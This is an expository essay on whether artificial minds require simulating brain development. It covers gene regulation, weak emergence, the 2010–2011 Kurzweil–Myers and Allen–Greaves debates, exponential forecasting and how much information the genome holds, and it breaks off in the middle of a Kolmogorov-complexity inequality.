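# Whether intelligence must be grown: genomes, cells, brain development and the prospects for artificial minds

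## What is in dispute, and the biology needed to follow it

A human brain grows from a single cell, the fertilised egg. The egg divides repeatedly, and over months some of the resulting cells become neurons, move into place and connect. Each cell uses the same DNA and responds to the cells around it. The DNA contains no drawing of the finished brain. Biologists and writers on technology disagree about what this means for artificial intelligence, and in particular about whether people must be able to simulate the growth of a living brain before they can build a machine as capable as a human mind.

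The disagreement combines two claims. The first is that intelligence emerges from the genome (an organism's complete DNA) and its cellular environment during development, the process by which a fertilised egg becomes an organism. The second is that a near-term technological singularity is therefore doubtful, because cells and protein folding are so hard to simulate. A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast.

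The claim about development is close to textbook biology, but the doubt about the singularity does not follow from it. A bird's wing also emerges from a genome during development, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903, when nobody could simulate that process. Minds may be unlike wings, but the comparison shows that the inference needs the further premise that the only way to make an artificial mind is to simulate the development of a natural one, or at least its cells.

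The biologist PZ Myers supplied such a premise in 2010, when he attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that engineers would soon reverse-engineer the brain. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers wrote that Kurzweil "has to simulate all of development from his codebase" and called predicting protein folding "an essential first step". Myers did not mention the singularity there, but anyone who accepts his premise has a reason to think artificial minds are far off. It is also possible to reject the premise and agree with Myers about embryos without drawing any conclusion about machines.

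### From DNA to a nervous system

DNA is a long molecule with four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order carries information. Its two strands pair up base by base, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. A human genome has about 3.1 billion. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell can make a working product, usually a protein. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, a related but shorter-lived molecule. A molecular machine called the ribosome then moves along the copy three bases at a time, adding one amino acid to a growing chain at each step. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind to and therefore what it does, such as speeding up a reaction or letting ions through a membrane.

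Humans have roughly 20,000 genes for proteins, and nearly every cell in the body carries all of them. A neuron differs from a liver cell because it uses different genes, in different amounts. Gene regulation is the control of which genes a cell uses, when, and how much. Much of it depends on transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA sequences and raise or lower how fast the cell copies a particular gene. Transcription factors are also products of genes, so genes affect one another in large networks, and what a cell does next depends on the current state of its network.

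A genome cannot start this process alone. Gross (2007) explains in *Novel Technique Shows When the Fertilized Egg's Genome Comes into Its Own* that the mother deposits messenger RNAs and some proteins in the egg as it forms, and that these direct the earliest stages after fertilisation. In mice, the embryo's own genome takes over at the two-cell stage. In humans, it does so between the four-cell and eight-cell stages, according to *Control of Maternal-to-Zygotic Transition in Human Embryos and Other Animal Species* (Tesarik, 2022). Cloning experiments show that an egg can reset a specialised adult cell so that it behaves like a newly fertilised egg. *From Zygote to Blastocyst*, a review of early pig development, attributes this to the molecules and cell structures already in the egg. Anyone who hopes to compute an organism from its DNA sequence therefore also needs a description of the egg.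 How much this description adds is a separate question, because the mother's cells made most of those molecules using her own genome.

As the embryo's cells multiply, they increasingly affect one another. One cell releases a molecule or displays it on its surface. The molecule binds to a receptor, a protein on a neighbouring cell, and sets off a chain of reactions that ends at the neighbour's DNA. The neighbour then begins to use some genes more and others less.

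The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides an example. In the young larva, either of two neighbouring cells can become the anchor cell, which later organises the growth of the uterus and vulva, but only one of them does. *Regulation of hlh-2 transcription during specification of the anchor cell* (Kim and Greenwald, 2025) describes the mechanism. Both cells contain a transcription factor, HLH-2, which promotes the production of a signalling protein, and both carry the receptor for that signal. When the receptor is active, the cell destroys its HLH-2. A cell that receives slightly more signal therefore sends less, so its neighbour receives less and sends more, and the small difference grows. The cell that keeps its HLH-2 becomes the anchor cell, and the other becomes part of the uterus. The initial difference comes from chance variation in timing one cell generation earlier, and each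 of the two cells becomes the anchor cell in half of all worms. If the signalling fails, both become anchor cells (*The role of lin-12 notch in C. elegans anchor cell proliferation*).

The two cells have the same DNA, and nothing in it determines which will become the anchor cell. The worm inherits a mechanism that reliably produces only one anchor cell. Myers's picture of development is right about cases like this. But a programmer could reproduce the outcome with a little random noise and two numbers that each reduce the other, without working out how HLH-2 folds. Nobody knows how much of brain development would allow such shortcuts, and the difficulty of simulating it depends heavily on the answer.

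Neurons are cells specialised for fast signalling. A neuron receives input on its branches, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly a hundred trillion or more synapses. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and most neuroscientists think this is the main physical basis of learning. Growth therefore produces a brain that can learn, but an adult mind also depends heavily on experience.

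### Weak and strong emergence

In its broadest sense, emergence means that a system of interacting parts has a property that no part has by itself. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this nominal emergence. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) gives water as an example. A cupful is fluid and transparent, but a single molecule is neither. Intelligence does emerge from cells in this sense, but saying so is not very informative, since nobody thought a single neuron was intelligent. Two narrower senses of emergence matter more.

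*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares, each alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live one survives only if two or three are. One starting cluster of five live squares spreads outward for a long time, sending small shapes away across the grid. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run the rules and watch. Even a calculator of unlimited power, he argued, would have to go through the same steps, only faster.

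Strong emergence is a far more radical idea. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are not deducible "even in principle" from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and that a sufficiently powerful reasoner could deduce the facts of biology from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. Bedau is even more doubtful. He found that philosophers who wanted scientific support for strong emergence, in embryonic cells among other places, kept citing the same few papers, most of them about twenty-five years old.

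The argument from biology requires only weak emergence. The objection that cells are too hard to simulate assumes that a good enough simulation would reproduce the brain. If intelligence were strongly emergent, even a perfect model of every protein would not be enough to derive it, and the difficulty of protein folding would be irrelevant.

Weak emergence supports part of the biologists' case. If the growth of a brain is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, no formula leads from genome to brain, and deriving the brain from the genome requires running the whole process, egg and surroundings included. This is an obstacle to computing a particular brain from a particular genome, but it leaves open whether intelligence can come from some other starting point. Bedau warned that step-by-step derivations can obscure simpler explanations that hold across systems with quite different parts. Many philosophers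 of mind go further and hold that mental states are "multiply realizable", meaning that the same state can occur in brains of different species and perhaps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* puts it, in "alien or artificial minds".

### Five ways to make a mind

How much anyone must know about cells depends on the method.

Developmental simulation, the most demanding approach, means computing a brain from its genome by simulating the growth of the organism. The simulation would have to include the contents of the egg, the regulation of thousands of genes, the signals and physical forces between dividing cells, and the paths of growing axons, all at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. Myers set that level at the interactions of every protein involved. The worm's anchor cell suggests that a considerably coarser level may sometimes be enough.

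Brain emulation skips growth. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a finished brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model so that it behaves as the original would. This requires knowing what adult neurons and synapses do, but not how they developed. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail that the model might need to capture, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the experts they polled thought the right level lay between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track electrical currents and the concentrations of small molecules. Protein concentrations and gene activity enter one level below that range. Two participants expected to need even finer detail, at least at first, and two thought that coarser models might be enough.

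An informal poll is weak evidence, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the question of which biological details are necessary central and unresolved. Their candidates include specific proteins, hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the hope that at some level one can summarise the finer details without changing what the brain does. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

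Reverse engineering the brain aims to find its principles of operation so that engineers can build them in another medium. How much cell biology this requires depends on where those principles lie. An engineer can ignore most of the chemistry if a few circuit designs and learning rules account for most of what the cortex does, but not if much of the computation happens inside individual neurons. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, expected the work to draw on physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development together, and foresaw "a long hard slog" in all of them.

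Training an artificial neural network requires no knowledge of cells. Engineers adjust the network's numerical weights on data until it performs well. Each unit typically adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, a design loosely borrowed from neurons. Training does require data, computing power and good learning algorithms, all of which are scarce. Today's leading AI systems all come from training, so anyone who argues that minds must be grown, or simulated cell by cell, has to explain what these systems lack or why progress through training will stall.

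Another option is to grow living neurons, usually from stem cells, and connect them to electronics. This approach uses biological development instead of imitating it. Experimenters need a lot of practical knowledge, such as which chemical signals turn a stem cell into a neuron and how to keep the tissue alive, but they don't need to be able to simulate a cell, because the cells fold their own proteins.

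Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, mentions two other methods, artificial evolution and direct programming, and thought the second unlikely to succeed. But the five are enough to show the problem with the inference. Poor simulations of cells are a decisive obstacle to developmental simulation and a possible one to emulation, but they are no obstacle to training. To defend the conclusion that artificial minds are far off, one has to show that the methods that avoid simulating cells will fail for other reasons.

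### What "singularity" and "intelligence" mean

Writers use "singularity" for at least three different predictions, which Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). "Accelerating change", which he associates with Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong form adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The "event horizon", from the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee what a world with smarter-than-human minds would be like. The "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on.

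Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion as the core meaning. He argues that getting from human-level AI to an explosion requires an "extendible" method of making AI, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. The first human-level AI need not come from such a method, as long as it soon leads to one. Machine learning probably qualifies, because a better learning algorithm or more learning should produce a more capable system. Brain emulation does not obviously qualify, since a more accurate copy of a human brain is still a human brain. But Chalmers expects that it would greatly help the search for an extendible method, for instance because emulated brains on fast hardware could do the research sooner. Living tissue has limits of speed and structure. A method that copies or uses a biological brain might therefore begin an intelligence explosion, but on Chalmers's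 account some other method would probably have to carry it further.

"Intelligence" in these arguments means ability. Chalmers stipulates that it is "to be measured wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions", and for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he restates the case in terms of particular capacities, such as skill at programming. Consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature, is a separate matter. Chalmers holds that nobody could deduce consciousness from the physical facts, yet he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. These views are consistent. A system that does science better than any person would transform the world whether or not it felt anything, and even a sound argument that only living brains can be conscious would not show that such a system is far away.

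## Ray Kurzweil against PZ Myers and Paul Allen, 2010 and 2011

The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers began with a press report. In August 2010 Kurzweil, who had popularised the idea of the singularity in a 2005 book, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence. Priya Ganapati covered the talk for Wired in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, which Gizmodo reprinted. She reported that Kurzweil said critics of the singularity had essentially one objection, that the brain is too complicated to copy, and that exponential progress would overcome it. The story also gave an estimate that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain, on the reasoning that the brain's design is in the genome, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and about half of that concerns the brain. Terry Sejnowski, who ran a computational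 neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed with the estimate.

Myers attacked the calculation in a blog post on 17 August. Kurzweil answered with an open letter on 20 August, and Myers replied the next day.

Kurzweil's letter corrected two points, the date and the role of the genome. Ganapati's story put reverse engineering "only a decade away", but Kurzweil had said two decades, and a corrected version, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives 2030. Kurzweil had used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than people suppose. In the letter he called this "an argument from information theory" and not a method for computing a brain from DNA. Even the uncorrected story quoted him as saying that the real objective was to understand the brain's "principle of operation" and not necessarily to build a grand simulation.

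Myers's misreading was partly excusable. The sentence that angered him most, that the design of the brain is in the genome, was a reporter's paraphrase, but Kurzweil had written almost the same thing himself. *Singularity Schtick*, by the science journalist John Horgan in Scientific American, quotes a blog post in which Kurzweil argues that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks because "the design is in the genome." Kurzweil did hold the view that Myers attacked, but Myers mistook it for the first step of a construction plan.

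### Myers's argument

Without the insults, the post of 17 August contains an argument in five steps:

1. The genome is data. The program is development, which uses that data and also depends on the cell's surroundings and history.
2. A protein's function depends on the other proteins it meets, the state of its cell and the state of neighbouring cells, so nobody can read the function off the protein's sequence.
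3. Anyone who wants to derive a brain from a genome must therefore simulate development, including what the proteins do to one another.
4. Kurzweil wants to derive a brain from a genome.
5. Kurzweil must therefore simulate development, which is a vastly larger job than writing a million lines of code.

The contrast between data and program in step 1 is less sharp than it sounds. Myers describes the genome as molecular tools wrapped in "bits of conditional logic", which is what programs consist of. Scripts are similarly ambiguous, since the software that runs a script reads the programmer's code as data. But Myers's argument doesn't rely on this distinction, only on the fact that a DNA sequence does nothing without a cell to read it, and that the outcome depends on a long series of interactions between cells.

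For step 2 Myers chose RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. RHEB acts on mTOR, an enzyme that adjusts a cell's growth to its supply of nutrients and to outside growth signals. mTOR works in two different protein assemblies. RHEB activates one, which makes the cell produce more protein, and inhibits the other, which normally activates a signalling protein called AKT. RHEB's effect therefore depends on which partners mTOR has, and this is not obvious from RHEB's amino acid sequence. Biologists discovered it by altering one protein at a time and measuring what happened to the others.

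His other example is the protein FABP7. To predict how much of it a cell contains, one has to know what the neighbouring cells are doing. In the embryonic mouse brain, certain cells make FABP7 in response to signals from adjacent cells, received through a receptor called Notch. Notch is a relative of the receptor that determines which of two worm cells becomes the anchor cell. Mice that lack two of the Notch receptors make much less FABP7 in the forebrain.

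These examples support step 2 well. Myers then drew a stronger conclusion, that nobody will simulate a whole brain without knowing "precisely and in complete detail" how RHEB works. That doesn't follow, because the description of RHEB that he quotes is itself a summary, with one arrow for activation and another for inhibition. A modeller who measured the strength of both effects could put them into a simulation and leave out the protein's shape. Myers partly conceded this when he wrote that a complete set of experimental measurements could conceivably replace the step from sequence to function, though he was sure that nobody would have one by 2020. So even a simulation of development could get the numbers it needs either by predicting how each protein folds or by measurement. Whether a manageable number of such summaries would be enough to grow a working brain in software is an open empirical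 question that can't be settled from the example of one protein.

### What Kurzweil accepted

In his letter, Kurzweil did not dispute the biology in steps 1 and 2. He agreed that genetic information takes "a complex route" to becoming a brain. He could also accept step 3, since it applies only to people who want to derive a brain from a genome. He rejected step 4, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Myers was describing developmental simulation, while Kurzweil had reverse engineering in mind.

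In his rejoinder of 21 August, Myers acknowledged that Kurzweil was now clearly saying that decoding the genome would not provide the necessary information. Myers then argued that Kurzweil's case for the brain's simplicity was flawed, that Kurzweil had not measured how much neuroscientists already knew, that the word "exponential" was not an explanation, and that Kurzweil had not said how the reverse engineering would proceed. Myers did not claim in any of these four arguments that engineers must simulate development. He still expected developmental biology to be one of several contributing fields, but by then the two men mainly disagreed about how much was left to learn about the brain and how fast anyone could learn it.

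Part of that disagreement was about repetition. Kurzweil pointed out in his letter that the cerebellum, which helps to control skilled movement, contains a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times, and that the cortex contains a more complicated module repeated about a billion times. He argued that someone who understood one module would therefore understand a great deal. Myers agreed that the cortex consists of broad arrays of similar elements, but he compared its pyramidal neurons, one of its main cell types, to snowflakes because each has its own shape and connections. He insisted that these differences matter.

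Copying a particular person's brain would require that person's actual connections, but for a generic brain Myers required only that the neurons not be identical. A designer might meet that requirement with a rule that produces suitable variation, or by letting the connections change with experience. Kurzweil had said at the summit that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until people trained it, and Myers later made much the same point when he compared the brain to a processor without software.

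The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange two days after the rejoinder in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), published by the New England Skeptical Society (The NESS). He thought both men were partly right but agreed more with Myers. He thought that computer modelling of the brain was going well and would eventually succeed, perhaps even in producing an artificial brain, and that Myers had been too harsh. But he found Kurzweil's picture of the brain too simple. Kurzweil had written about the brain before it interacts with its environment, and Novella replied that no such brain exists, because the visual system, for instance, organises itself partly in response to what the eyes see. Novella also denied that cortical modules simply repeat, since each copy connects to the rest of the brain in its own meaningful pattern. The primary visual cortex is easier to understand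 because its neurons form an orderly grid that matches the field of view, but he warned against treating it as typical. For regions that deal with abstract thought, he wrote, nobody knew how a pattern of connections could represent a single word.

Horgan argued more broadly that over the previous decade or two, neuroscientists and geneticists had mostly discovered "deeper and deeper levels of complexity", and that this had held up medicine. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, the promised treatments had largely failed to appear. Medicine is an imperfect test of Kurzweil's claim, because a treatment has to work safely in a sick body and an engineer copying a principle has no such constraint. But the genome project, one of Kurzweil's favourite examples of exponential progress, shows that rapid growth in data does not guarantee rapid growth in understanding. Biologists collected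 the data faster than many people had expected, yet ten years later they understood common diseases only a little better.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also set up a brain research institute, turned a similar observation into a general argument against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. He and his colleague Mark Greaves published it in MIT Technology Review as *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Their main idea, the "complexity brake", was that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's neural structure is "getting harder as we learn more". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their reason, which is that a computer contains billions of identical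 transistors, while evolution has shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing.

Allen and Greaves made a broader argument than Myers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045. Understanding would come too slowly because of the complexity brake and because discoveries in neuroscience arrive irregularly. Duplication would fail because even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave. They also thought AI research was still far from building an equivalent from scratch and was subject to the same brake.

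This is a better argument for late artificial minds than the one from protein folding, because it at least considers methods that avoid simulating cells. Its weak point is Allen and Greaves's claim, quoted by knoxa in *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of argument maps, that "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity" until science understands cognition in depth. They treated this as close to obvious. But engineers train neural networks without a theory of cognition, so slow progress in neuroscience need not slow them down.

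Their doubts about duplicating brains have held up better. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026 by the Allen Institute, which Allen co-founded, reports that scientists now expect a human brain to be emulated eventually. They think it will take a few more decades, which could easily mean after 2045.

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine on 19 October with *Kurzweil responds*. He began by complaining that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument concerned levels of detail. To make an artificial pancreas, he wrote, engineers can work out the basic function of one insulin-producing cell and extend the result to a large group of them, without having to model every component of every cell. He granted that the brain varies much more than the pancreas, but maintained that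 it also repeats its functions on a massive scale.

The analogy shows that a system with very complicated details can still have a simple description at the level an engineer cares about. It works for the pancreas because biologists know that those cells have to sense glucose and release the right amount of insulin. Nobody in 2011 could give a comparable description of what a patch of cortex does, and finding one was a large part of the work Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to finish by 2030.

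### Does exponential growth give a date?

Myers's best criticism was that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it. "Why not say 5 years? Why not 50?" Myers asked. He pointed out that a penny in a bank account also grows exponentially, but it won't be a million dollars in twenty years.

The complaint is easy to make precise. A forecast from exponential growth needs a current level, a target and a doubling time. The wait is then

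wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level).

For computer hardware, all three numbers exist. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one about every sixteen months. A target was already available in 2010, when Ganapati cited IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha's estimate that simulating the human brain would need at least 36.8 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). IBM expected to have a 20-petaflop machine the following year, less than one doubling short of that target.

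The formula also shows why Kurzweil was relaxed about uncertainty. When growth is fast and steady, even a huge mistake about the target causes a fairly modest delay. Suppose Modha's estimate was a thousand times too low because a good simulation needs far more chemical detail. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so at sixteen months each, equally affordable computing would arrive about thirteen years later.

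But Kurzweil's forecast for 2030 was about understanding, which has no agreed unit of measurement. The target is also vague. Novella noted that Kurzweil could claim success at almost any point because the forecast refers to "basic" principles, and that one could argue neuroscientists had already reached the target in 2010.

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once is a rough substitute. The Allen Institute puts it at between tens of thousands and millions in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago. That is a doubling time of almost four years, nearly three times as long as for computing. At this rate, it would take about 60 years to get from a million neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain, and almost 90 years from ten thousand. These figures are only an illustration, because researchers may not need to record every neuron to find the brain's principles,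 and a new technique could speed up progress. Still, nothing in them supports a date of 2030. Kurzweil had applied the growth rate of computing to neuroscience, which advances at a different rate.

Novella suggested, with figures he called symbolic, that in some fields each further 1% of progress is ten times as hard as the last. Tools that double in power every sixteen months take about four and a half years to become ten times as powerful, so in such a field their exponential improvement would produce only a steady 1% of progress in each such period. Novella observed that sequencing the genome was different because the last tenth was about as hard as the first.

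The same test counts against Kurzweil's critics. Nobody has measured how much the complexity brake slows neuroscience, and Allen and Greaves gave no figures for it. AI Impacts criticized them on this point, arguing that knowing only that progress is slow and the goal is distant doesn't tell us whether people will reach it by a given year. Myers's position was safer because he named no date for understanding the brain. His argument shows that Kurzweil had not justified the 2030 date, but not that 2030 was too early.

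### Kurzweil's forecast in 2024

Kurzweil has kept his dates but attached different events to them. In 2010 he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030. O'Keefe (2013) asked him in a Fortune interview, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, when engineers could build a functioning artificial brain, and he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". In the 2024 book, he predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He had made that prediction as early as 1999. A machine could pass such a test without anyone understanding the brain, so success in 2029 would not confirm the forecast that Myers attacked.

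Forecasts have moved toward Kurzweil's prediction about AI. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later reached 2026.

His explanation for this progress also differs from the one he gave in 2010. He credits cheap computing and large amounts of training data with making neural networks with many layers practical. He writes that researchers devised the basic method before they understood in detail how biological networks are organised, and that one of its main advantages is that it lets people "solve problems without understanding them". This answers Allen and Greaves more effectively than his pancreas example did. Kurzweil also describes his own version of the complexity brake, which he calls the "complexity ceiling". In AI systems built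 from hand-written rules, any combination of rules can cause an unexpected failure. Ten rules have 1,023 possible combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Eventually each new rule that fixes one problem creates several more. Kurzweil's solution is to let a network learn from examples instead of writing rules for it.

Myers's complaint about the baseline is therefore weaker against the 2024 forecast for AI, which relies on computing power, a quantity that people have measured for decades. The forecast no longer depends on neuroscientists finishing their work on schedule. But computing power is not intelligence, so the book's argument also assumes that more computing power will keep producing more intelligence.

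The forecast for 2045 does depend on biology. Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a merger of people with AI. He expects devices to connect the upper layers of the human cortex to computers during the 2030s and eventually multiply human intelligence by millions. Engineers who want to extend a living brain must know how its cells signal, how its circuits represent thoughts, and how the tissue reacts to an implant. Training a larger network does not remove the need for that knowledge, although a capable AI might help find it. The biologists' doubts of 2010 and 2011 therefore apply more directly to Kurzweil's Singularity than to the arrival of human-level AI.

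## How much information a genome holds, and what it says about the brain

Kurzweil inferred from the small size of the genome that the brain's design is simple. His argument does not depend on any of his dates, and it is mostly sound. But he gave a bad reason for his figure of 50 million bytes, and even from a correct figure we can learn less about building a mind than he thought.

### From base pairs to lines of code

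The calculation that Ganapati reported starts with the size of the genome. Each base is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so 3.1 billion base pairs hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded to 800 million. He estimated that this could be compressed to 50 million bytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and reached a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. His figure for the compressed genome has varied. *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 essay for Edge, gives 23 million bytes, while in a later talk Kurzweil (2007) gave 50 to 100 million.

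The starting figure is right for one copy of the genome. Human cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but the second adds little information because any two people's DNA is about 99.6% similar (Dynomight, *How Much Information is in DNA*, 2025).

The compression step is wrong. Kurzweil claimed that lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original, could shrink the genome so much because the genome is full of repeats. His example was Alu, a sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Perfect repeats would take almost no space after the first, but the copies of Alu have been mutating separately for millions of years. Suppose one copy is 300 bases long and differs from the standard version in 30 scattered places. Writing it out in full takes 600 bits. Recording only the places that differ and the base at each takes about 185. That saves about two thirds of the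 space rather than nearly all of it, and Dynomight estimates that repeats of every kind make up only 50 to 60% of the genome.

Real compressors do about as well as this example suggests. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) reports the best result so far on a standard test, compressing a complete human genome to about 539 million bytes, or roughly 1.4 bits per base. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* describes a neural network that reached 1.47 bits and came fourth. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes would require 0.13 bits per base, about one eleventh of the record. Dynomight explains that programs that shrink a person's genome by more than 99% store only its differences from a reference genome. The reference contains the design that all humans share, which is what Kurzweil needed to count.

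Nobody can prove that 539 million bytes is close to the limit, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of a sequence. But an elevenfold improvement looks unlikely. *Hecate* (2026), a paper on another genomic compressor, calls the known bounds on compression without a reference sequence "rigid and disappointing".

A better reason for a figure near 50 million is that most of the genome may not matter. Biologists estimate how much matters by looking for purifying selection, the tendency of harmful mutations to disappear from a population. If mutations at a position are harmful, the base there presumably does something. The estimate in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* is equivalent to about 64 million of the genome's 775 million bytes. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*,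 combined maps of chemical activity along the genome with genetic differences among living people and inferred that mutations are harmful, mostly weakly, in about 7 to 9% of the DNA that does not code for proteins. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* reports a range of 3 to 15% across evolutionary studies, equivalent to 23 to 116 million bytes.

Kurzweil's 50 million bytes is 6.5% of the genome, well within that range, and even his 23 million just about fits. So the share of functional DNA could justify his figure, although compression cannot. But he would have to change his argument, because in 2007 he said his compressed figure included so-called junk DNA, which he did not consider junk.

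A well-known estimate from the ENCODE project, which mapped activity along the genome, puts the functional share much higher, at about 80%, or 620 million bytes. But ENCODE counted any region with a detectable biochemical event, such as copying into RNA, and cells copy a lot of DNA into RNA that they then discard. Selection is a better guide to how much information an organism needs, but it is still rough, because a position under selection may work equally well with either of two bases and so carry less than two bits.

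Dynomight proposes a more direct measure, the shortest DNA that would still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities. Dynomight guesses that it would be between 2% and 25% of the present length, though nobody knows how to test this. For one copy of the genome, that is about 15 to 190 million bytes. Dynomight's own range, 60 to 750 million, is four times higher because it covers both copies and counts the two bits per base twice.

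The last two steps matter less. Ganapati's story gives no reason for assigning half of the genome to the brain, and no clean division exists, since neurons and liver cells share most of their basic machinery. Using the whole genome gives an upper limit and only doubles the answer. The conversion to lines of code compares compressed information with ordinary source code, which is repetitive and could be compressed several-fold. Twenty-five million bytes of fully compressed information is therefore more like several million lines.

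Kurzweil also often pointed out that his figure was smaller than Microsoft Word. But programmers divide software like Word into named parts so that colleagues can follow the code, whereas evolution does not select genomes for readability. Compression also makes any text harder to read, because it removes the text's regularities.

### The cost of listing every connection

The connectome, the map of all the neurons and their connections, would be vastly larger than the genome if somebody wrote it out as a list. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, recording the neuron at the other end of each one takes

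10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 trillion bytes.

That is about 580,000 times the 775 million bytes of the genome.

Other ways of counting change the total, but it remains far larger than the genome. Because most connections are local, *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows only 20 bits per synapse, enough to identify one neuron among a million nearby. The list of connections is then still more than 300,000 times the size of the genome. The same paper adds two bytes for the state of each synapse, which brings the total back to 36 bits per synapse. Crosscombe and Sato (2023), in *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems*, arrive at 4.6 petabytes, ten times the figure above, partly because they assume 7,000 synapses per neuron. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives a far higher figure, 10²² bits, by using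 one bit for every possible pair of neurons. This is a very inefficient way to describe a brain, because nearly all of those bits would record that two neurons are not connected.

The genome can hold far less information than the brain's wiring contains, a gap known as the genomic bottleneck. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) draws the usual conclusion that the genome specifies a process for building a brain that can learn, rather than the finished brain. Kurzweil had reached much the same view by 2001. In the Edge essay, he estimated that the wiring contains a million times as much information as the genome, and argued that the genome must specify processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

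A small example shows how a short rule can generate a large structure. Imagine a row of cells of two types, A and B. In each round, every A divides into an A followed by a B, and every B turns into an A. Starting from a single A, the row grows as follows:

A → AB → ABA → ABAAB → ABAABABA

After 30 rounds it contains 2,178,309 cells in a definite order. Listing them at one bit per cell would take more than two million bits, yet the two rules, the starting cell and the number 30 fit into a couple of sentences. Wiring can be described just as briefly. Connecting each A to the nearest B on its right takes one more sentence to describe and produces about 1.3 million connections, which would take some 28 million bits to list.

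There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so the programs that could fit in a genome can generate only a tiny fraction of all possible brains. Any innate part of a brain's wiring must come from one of those programs, and the rest of the detail has to come from chance or experience.

### What the genome limits

Kolmogorov complexity makes the argument precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print a description of x and stop. Choosing a different general-purpose computer changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because any such computer can imitate any other if its program begins with suitable instructions. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, sets out these definitions in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012).

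Let D be the brain's innate design, meaning its structure and learning rules before it learns from experience. Let G be the genome, E the egg cell and womb, P the physics that runs them, and N any developmental noise that matters. Then

K(D) ≤ K(G) + K(E | G) + K(P) + K(N) + c.

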